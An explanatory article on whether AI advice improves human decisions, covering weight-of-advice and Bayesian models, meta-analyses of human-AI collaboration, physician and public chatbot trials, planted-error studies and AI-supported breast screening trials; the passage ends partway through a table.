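# AI advice and the quality of human decisions: when it helps, when it hurts, and why more use is not always better

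## What does it mean for an AI adviser to improve a decision?

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a person a recommendation, forecast or diagnosis and leaves the decision to that person. Some advisers do one job inside an institution, such as reading chest X-rays or scoring loan applications. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people consult on their own initiative before seeing a doctor or signing a contract. Researchers in psychology, computer science, medicine and economics study whether people decide better with such advice than without it. Their answers vary considerably, partly because the systems and tasks differ and partly because "better" and "more AI" each have several meanings.

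Some of the clearest figures on how common AI advice has become are from medicine. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research from October 2026 on about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. The research measured use, not outcomes, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 15% said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

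### A judgment, then advice, then a decision

Many experiments borrow the judge-adviser system, a design that psychologists developed in the 1990s to study advice between people. The "judge" is the person who decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, follows the usual order. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and made a final prediction. The first answer gives the researcher a baseline for measuring change.

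Some workplaces follow this design. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) gives the example of ClearRead Xray, a diagnostic product that hundreds of institutions use. It advises radiologists only after they have made their own first reading. Plenty of everyday use is different. Someone who asks a chatbot first and forms a view from its answer has no earlier judgment on record, so the effect of the advice is much harder to isolate.

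When the judgment is a number, researchers usually report the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 80 coats, an AI forecasts 100, and the manager settles on 88. The manager has moved 8 of the 20 coats between the two forecasts, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the manager copied it.

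Real values are often close to that example. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. On average, they gave a weight of 0.38 to advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI, 0.41 when the label was a personal AI assistant and 0.44 when it was a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the recommendations beforehand, so participants were responding to labels and numbers, not to live systems. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people copied it and the rest ignored it.

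The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice helped. Here it is 0.4 however many coats the shop sells. If the shop sells 95, the manager's error has shrunk from 15 to 7, but if it sells 82, the error has grown from 2 to 6.

### Why a sensible person moves only part of the way

How far a manager should move from an initial forecast of 80 depends on how reliable the two forecasts are, and a standard method exists for working this out. Moving only to 88 may look stubborn, but it isn't necessarily a mistake.

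Before the advice arrives, the manager has a prior belief, meaning a best guess together with some uncertainty around it. Let that belief be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at 80 and a variance of 100. Variance is the average squared error, so a typical miss is about 10 coats. The manager treats the AI's forecast of 100 as the true figure plus a random error, also bell-shaped, with a variance of 150. A possible sales figure x becomes less plausible the further it lies from 80, and less plausible the further it lies from 100. With bell curves, the penalty for distance is the squared distance divided by the variance, so the most plausible x is the one that makes this sum smallest:

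(x − 80)² / 100 + (x − 100)² / 150

The sum is smallest where the two pulls balance, which happens when (x − 80)/100 = (100 − x)/150. The solution is x = 88, where both sides equal 0.08. The updated belief is again a bell curve, so the manager's best estimate is 88 whether we take the peak or the mean.

Precision is the name for 1 divided by the variance. In those terms the rule is a precision-weighted average:

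decision = (own precision × own judgment + advice precision × advice) / (own precision + advice precision)

The weight on the advice is its share of the total precision, here (1/150) / (1/100 + 1/150), or 0.4. A person who updates a prior belief in this way, by the rules of probability, is a Bayesian. Adding a second adviser increases the total precision, so the weight on every other source falls.

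The variance of 150 is the manager's opinion of the AI. Liu and Sinchaisri, who build their model of advice on this rule, call the corresponding quantity perceived precision and keep it apart from the way the recommendations really come about. The gap between the two can decide whether advice helps. Assume that the manager's own variance really is 100 and that the two errors are independent. At a weight of 0.4, the average squared error of the final forecast is

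0.6² × 100 + 0.4² × (true variance of the advice)

If the manager is right about the AI and its variance is 150, this comes to 60, which is better than the manager alone (100) or the AI alone (150). If the AI is much worse than the manager believes, with a true variance of 600, the result is 132, and the manager would have done better not to ask. If the AI is much better than the manager believes, with a variance of 25, the result is 40, which is far better than 100, but copying the AI would have reduced the error to 25. The manager behaves the same way in all three cases. The manager breaks even when the AI's true variance is 400, which makes its typical miss twice the manager's own.

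People differ widely in how they perceive AI. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, asked American adults whether they trust AI tools to provide reliable health information. Among those who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 69% trusted the tools a great deal or a fair amount, against 18% of those who had not. The survey did not measure how precise people think AI advice is, and people who already trust AI are presumably more likely to try it. Still, the gap is so wide that different people will probably give the same recommendation very different weights. It is less safe to infer from a low weight that a person thinks the advice is imprecise. Liu and Sinchaisri caution that this inference holds only if people combine advice in the way the model assumes.

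### Better than whom?

So far "better" has mostly meant better than the person would have done alone, which is called augmentation. Researchers also compare the person with AI to the AI alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines it with two inequalities. If H is the human's first answer, A the AI's answer, F the final answer and X the truth, synergy requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

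Suppose a doctor judges 100 yes-or-no cases. The doctor's first answer is right in 70 of them and the AI's answer is right in 80, though not always the same ones.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 16 | 78 |

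The doctor with AI gets 78 cases right. That is eight more than the doctor alone, so there is augmentation, but two fewer than the AI alone, so there is no complementarity. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after buying the AI will report a success, while a researcher who also scored the AI by itself will report a shortfall, and both will be correct. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, finds augmentation without complementarity on average across human-AI combinations.

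The right comparison depends on the alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems implicitly expect the combination to beat both the human and the AI working alone, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two. That standard is fair where the AI could do the job unaided. Where the law or patients' wishes keep the decision with a doctor, the AI can't decide alone, so the natural baseline is the doctor without AI. The AI's own score is still useful in that case because it gives some idea of how much good advice the doctor is rejecting.

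Many studies measure how well a person decides alone by using their first judgment, made before they see the advice. But people may improve on a second look even without advice, so a study needs a comparison group that receives none to separate the effect of the advice from that of the second look.

Advice can improve a judgment only if it contradicts it, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out, and the middle rows of the table show the 30 cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such disagreements by who was right and what the person did. The four cases in which the doctor gave up a right answer for a wrong one are over-reliance. The eight in which the doctor kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one are under-reliance (the paper's own term is "incorrect self-reliance"). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how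 researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The doctor has some of this ability, having followed 60% of the correct advice and 40% of the incorrect advice. Someone who followed the AI in a random share of the disagreements would get between 70 and 80 cases right on average, while someone who could always tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acted on it, would get 90 right.

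In the last row, the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer, and the record doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* leaves such cases out for that reason, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty about studies that treat agreement with the AI as reliance on it. Yet a doctor who was about to order another test, and stops because the AI agrees, has lost a chance to catch the error. It therefore makes sense to define over-reliance more broadly, as following AI advice when one's own judgment or further checking would have led to a better decision. An experiment that only counts how often people switch to the AI's answer will miss some over-reliance of this kind.

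All these comparisons count right answers but not the time or money spent getting them. Wolczynski and colleagues want to judge an adviser by the value it adds to what the expert achieves alone, minus the time the expert spends reconciling conflicting advice. They cite the precedent of double reading, in which two radiologists examine every image. Double reading improves accuracy, but American hospitals have not widely adopted it because it is expensive. By that standard, eight extra right answers might or might not justify the time spent resolving 30 disagreements.

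### More decisions, more weight or more accurate advice

"More AI" can mean that people consult AI in a larger share of their decisions, that they give its advice more weight when they consult it, or that the advice becomes more accurate.

Adoption, written p, is the share of decisions, from 0 to 1, in which people consult the AI. Surveys seldom measure it. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they use AI professionally. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that only 17% use it for help with diagnosis, and even that is a share of physicians, not of diagnoses. Liu and Sinchaisri measured adoption directly in part of their experiment, where participants had to type in a code to see the personal AI's forecast. Participants saw the forecast in 50.7% of rounds when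 the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten. The tasks changed along with the codes, so typing effort may not explain the whole drop. Most participants did the same thing in both four-character rounds, with 29 getting the forecast both times and 28 never getting it. The other 12 got it once.

A person may consult an AI constantly but give its advice little weight. When there is another adviser, the useful measure is relative trust, written t, which is the AI's influence when consulted divided by the combined influence of the other adviser and the person's own prior view. In the rounds that showed both AI forecasts, Liu and Sinchaisri estimated weights of 0.28 on the personal AI, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.35 on the participant's first forecast. Relative trust in the personal AI was therefore 0.28 / (0.37 + 0.35), or 0.39.

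The shop manager's forecast shows why these changes should be treated separately. The true variances are still 100 for the manager and 150 for the AI.

- If the manager consults the AI in a share p of decisions and always gives it a weight of 0.4, the average squared error is 100 − 40p. More adoption lowers the error in a straight line, from 100 to 60.
- If the manager always consults the AI at a weight of 0.4 and the AI becomes more accurate, the error also falls steadily.
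- If the manager always consults the AI and gives it more and more weight, the error falls from 100 at a weight of 0 to 60 at a weight of 0.4. Then it turns. At 0.8 it is back at 100, and at 1 it is 150.

The last relationship is non-monotonic, which means that it changes direction. A graph of error against weight is U-shaped, with error falling until the weight reaches 0.4 and then rising to well above its starting level. If the graph shows forecast quality instead of error, the same relationship forms a hump, so comparing two curves requires knowing what each vertical axis measures. Comparing only two points on such a curve can mislead badly. A researcher who looked only at weights of 0 and 0.8 would conclude that advice makes no difference, and one who looked only at 0.4 and 0.8 would conclude that more trust in AI does harm.

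If the manager instead copies the AI outright, adopting its advice as the decision, the error rises in a straight line from 100 to 150 as the manager consults it more often. Adoption can produce a hump-shaped or U-shaped curve only if something else also depends on how often people consult the AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, that is the recommendation of a rival adviser, who must settle on one without knowing whether the person will also ask an AI.

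## Do people decide better with AI advice in controlled experiments?

On average, people in controlled experiments decide better with AI advice than without it. But they tend to do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. In the older experiments, this happened when the AI was better than the person. Much of the evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones.

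Vaccaro and colleagues searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and included 74. To be included, a paper had to report how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because researchers often tested several versions of a system or used several measures of success. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is largely a meta-analysis of advice.

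Most of the AI systems in it were classifiers and other traditional models, not chatbots, and all of them predate the assistants people use today. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the quality of current AI advice. They are better evidence of how people handle advice from a system that is more accurate, or less accurate, than they are.

### The average gain and the average loss

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

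g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose people working alone average 55% on a task, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If people with AI average 61.4%, the difference is 6.4 points, so g is 6.4 divided by 10, or 0.64. The full formula for g also includes a small correction for small samples.

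Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people working alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points.

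The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated. Less precise experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers and journals favour positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the loss. Results also varied widely around both averages, depending partly on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with.

| Results included | g against the better of human or AI | 95% interval |
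|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the results concern creative tasks. Their average is clearly higher than the average for decisions, but not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that writing a document or making an image includes routine work that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

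The results differ much more when split by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that gave similar participants the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but copying it every time would have raised it by another 4.

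People could have reached 69% without any ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI scored 73% on the reviews and people alone scored 55%, so someone who copied the AI on a random 78% of them and judged the rest unaided would have an expected score of 69% (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55). When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Copying the AI on a random share of the images would have lowered people's expected score below 81%, so these participants must have used the advice more selectively, perhaps by following it mainly on the birds they found hard.

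Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust someone else's answer. This is a plausible hypothesis, but spotting fake reviews and recognising birds differ in other ways too. People improved most on their own unaided performance when the AI was stronger than they were, with an average g of 0.74. The experiments with a stronger AI therefore show the most augmentation but the least complementarity.

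### Most participants never learned whether the advice was right

In the meta-analysis, adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's advice made no clear difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 studies and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn how good the AI was. Researchers told participants the correct answers as they went along in only 10 studies, which supplied 98 of the 370 results.

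Without this feedback, people with AI did somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.17), and with it they did slightly better (0.12), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its advice, with an average of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it (95% interval for the difference, 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference.

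Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right in each case. If so, the earlier finding that explanations make no difference may come from averaging a benefit in one setting with a harm in another. The average loss of 0.23 still describes the experiments, but it becomes weaker evidence that people are inherently bad at using advice, because most participants had little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

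The evidence for this is thin, though. Only 24 results, from at most four studies, involve both feedback and explanations. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also note that learning is harder when feedback is late or noisy, as it often is outside a laboratory.

### The pattern persists with generative AI

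*AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone released in October 2026, covers only generative AI and overlaps very little with their earlier collection. They had AI agents find the papers, judge whether each one qualified and extract the numbers. The latest run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average g of 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). But they did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, with an average g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

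The second figure rests on much less evidence, because researchers reported the AI's own score for only 171 of the results. It is also sensitive to a few unusual experiments. Without them, the loss shrinks to 0.20, so it would be rash to conclude that people have become worse at using AI since the earlier meta-analysis. This time, explanations and dividing the work between person and AI were both associated with larger gains over people alone, but these findings come from comparisons between studies rather than from experiments.

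Having agents read the papers introduces risks. When a model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of the original ones about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The human checks used equally small samples. Still, two largely separate collections of studies, one mostly of older systems and one of generative AI, show results in the same direction.

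### Physicians with a chatbot

Several trials with physicians also tested the model alone on the same cases. This helps show where the AI's advantage gets lost, which an average over hundreds of tasks can't do.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives most prominence to a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using either conventional resources, such as online references, or those resources plus GPT-4. Raters scored the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. The two groups scored almost the same, and GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either.

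*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring but changed how physicians worked with the model. A customised GPT-4 gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's and pointed out where the two differed. Physicians pasted in the entire case. Some of the 70 participants saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the others answered first.

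In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Their 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, completed 556 case evaluations. An answer counted as correct if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the right one. Clinicians in the AI group gave an answer, saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

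| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 27 | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 43 | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since the first two trials graded reasoning and the third counted correct diagnoses. In the first trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians without it, and access to it raised physicians' scores by only 2 points. In the kidney trial, seeing GPT-5's suggestions closed about half the gap. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial closed roughly half the gap or more, depending on the order in which they used the model and on whether the model alone scored 87%, the figure in the paper's results, or 90%, the figure in its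 abstract. Their final scores were not statistically distinguishable from the model's.

Everett and colleagues may well be right that their way of working explains the difference from the earlier trial, but they didn't randomly assign physicians to their version or the ordinary one. Their 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of physicians who then received the AI's opinion, so the gain in that group includes whatever a second look alone would have added. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes drew on them.

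The kidney trial shows that a person's first answer can be a misleading baseline. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. This difference may be due to chance, or people may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. A before-and-after comparison would put the AI's benefit at 32 percentage points, while the comparison between randomly assigned groups puts it at 20.

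In the same trial, under-reliance on GPT-5 left clinicians with far more wrong answers than over-reliance did. In 178 cases, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Clinicians corrected themselves in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician, so this figure doesn't show how often bad advice misleads people who receive it.

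Results elsewhere range from modest to very large. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another October 2026 review, reports that GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient-management decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Bentegeac and colleagues take that result as a sign that preparing users matters, but all 60 physicians had received AI training, so the trial can't separate the effect of training from that of access.

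Pooling such trials has not yet given a clear answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies but could use only two to calculate the average gain in diagnosis and management scores. That gain was 4.88 percentage points, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result might fall, ran from −31.65 to 41.42.

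*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* casts some doubt on poor prompting as an explanation for why physicians get less out of a model than it can give. The study sorted chat logs from two randomised trials by whether the physician had pasted in the whole case, pasted parts of it, summarised it or typed short queries. None of the four approaches was associated with higher scores.

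### Members of the public assessing symptoms

Describing the problem is a more serious obstacle for people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

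When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

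Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to trace where the models' advantage was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so a good part of the advantage was lost before participants had any advice to accept or reject. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

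Participants then lost about half of what was left. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

These results make the model's solo score a misleading benchmark for home use. A model can score 94.9% only if someone first writes down all the relevant facts and leaves out the distractions, and a patient may not know which facts are relevant. Comparing the chatbot groups with the control group is closer to the choice a sick person faces. All three models date from 2024, and a newer assistant that asks better questions might lose less accuracy in conversation. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The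 simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted real people's results, so claims of improvement would need testing with real users.

### When researchers plant wrong advice

A good model makes few mistakes, so some researchers plant errors in its advice to see how people respond to them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

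The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since half of the advice in the flawed set was sound, the drop on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large. Training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. But every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed set was worse than no advice.

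A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The intervention was more than a nudge, because the rating averaged the judgments of three other language models and so gave the physicians new information about each case.

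In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave had people solve reasoning problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant's answers were right or wrong. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the problems right, while those who had it got 31.5% right when it was wrong. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved performance but didn't remove the harm from wrong advice.

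These figures don't mean that the assistant was harmful overall. The effect size that Shaw and Nave report for right versus wrong advice implies that people scored about 71% when the assistant was right. If it is wrong in a share e of problems, and people respond to each kind of advice as they did in the experiment, their expected score is

71 × (1 − e) + 31.5 × e

This equals the unaided 45.8 when e is about 0.64, so the assistant would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the problems before people did better without it. A planted-error experiment can measure how much harm an error does, but the overall effect depends on how often errors happen, and in these experiments the researchers chose that rate. A physician who has learned that a model is usually right may be acting sensibly even when they accept a planted error.

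People can also avoid a mistake by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose details that a weak language model would almost always get wrong. In one experiment, 44% of answers were "I don't know" when no AI was available, compared with 3% when participants could ask an AI for advice.

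Another of the five experiments measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, accuracy was 28% and average confidence was 29.6. With AI available, accuracy fell to 10% and confidence rose to 75.9. People were wrong more often and less aware of it, although the design gave them almost no chance of receiving good advice. Stronger models often answered the same questions correctly.

### Short tasks, small stakes and access that is either on or off

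Most of these experiments resemble early use of a new tool more than long-term use. Berger and colleagues coded the 370 results in the older meta-analysis and found that all of them came from artificial laboratory or online settings. Most came from a single session, and the median number of decisions per participant was 30. In the kidney trial, 38 of the 97 clinicians had never used a language model. With more practice, people might learn which suggestions to accept, or they might stop checking them, and a one-hour session can't show which.

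Mistakes in these experiments also have little consequence for participants. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether higher stakes change behavior by paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one. In an experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those who could consult the AI asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of six questions, compared with 5.27 without the payments, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily people follow bad advice. However, these stakes were still far lower than in decisions where a patient's life is at risk, and people making those decisions may also be tired and short of time.

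Those requests correspond to an adoption rate, p, of about 0.88 without payments and 0.76 with them. Such figures are rare because only 8 of the 370 older results come from designs in which people could ask for advice when they wanted it, and chatbot trials typically compare a group with access to a group without it. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment does provide these figures, but its participants chose how often to ask. Those with money at stake asked less often and may also have treated the answers more sceptically, so the rise in accuracy can't be attributed to lower adoption alone.

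To measure how decision quality changes with adoption, researchers would have to randomly assign the share of decisions on which each person gets advice, such as a quarter, half or all of them. They could find a hump-shaped or U-shaped relationship only if the experiment also included something that responds to that share, such as a rival adviser.

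## Does the advice help in clinics, courts and banks?

In studies of real decisions, the effects of AI advice vary by setting. In breast screening, radiologists with AI support have found more cancers, and in one large trial they did so with a much smaller reading workload. Risk scores have changed some judges' decisions, but with no detectable effect on crime or missed hearings. At a German savings bank, customers did better with advice from a banker who had used AI than with advice from the AI alone, though the experiment didn't test whether either was better than no advice.

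These studies also test different uses of AI. A hospital can let software replace one of the two people who read each scan, use it to decide which scans get more attention, or show its assessment to the person who decides. Only the last is advice, and the largest clinical studies combine it with the other uses.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Screening programmes in both countries normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore did all three jobs by sorting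 the scans, replacing the second reader on many of them and advising the remaining radiologists.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. But a higher detection rate alone doesn't prove that screening has improved. Doctors confirm a cancer at screening only in women they call back for more tests, so the rate doesn't show how many cancers they miss. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm.

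The main outcome of MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. It doesn't establish a decrease, although the university headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases".

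Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The formula is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, which implies that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening. The same calculation gives about 262 in the other group. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding extra cancers, not from missing fewer. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may help those women, but others might never have needed treatment.

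Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Swedish women in the AI group therefore got screening that was probably at least as good, and radiologists spent much less time on it. The trial can't show how much the marks on the scans contributed, because the AI group also had a different reading arrangement.

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The authors include staff of Vara, which makes the AI system.

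Vara's software tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as normal, which helped radiologists sort their queue. It gave no advice at first on the most suspicious scans, but if a radiologist judged one to be unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the possible cancer and prompted the radiologist to look again. With this "safety net", as in the judge-adviser experiments, people made their own judgment before they saw the advice.

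The alert appeared on 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of them. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Researchers will need two or three years of follow-up to learn whether radiologists were right to reject the remaining alerts.

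### When users choose when to use AI

The overall comparison in PRAIM was harder to make. A scan counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not zoom in on all four images at once. The scans read without AI therefore contained more cancers, which made AI look less useful than it was. Some radiologists also used AI far more than others.

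To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the probability e that a scan would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag. They used a method called overlap weighting, which gives each scan in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and each scan in the control group a weight of e. Suppose two radiologists used AI on 90 of 100 scans with the same tag, so e is 0.9. Those 90 scans get a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10 get 0.9 each. The weights in each group add up to 9, so the pair's scans with AI count as much as their scans without it.

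| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
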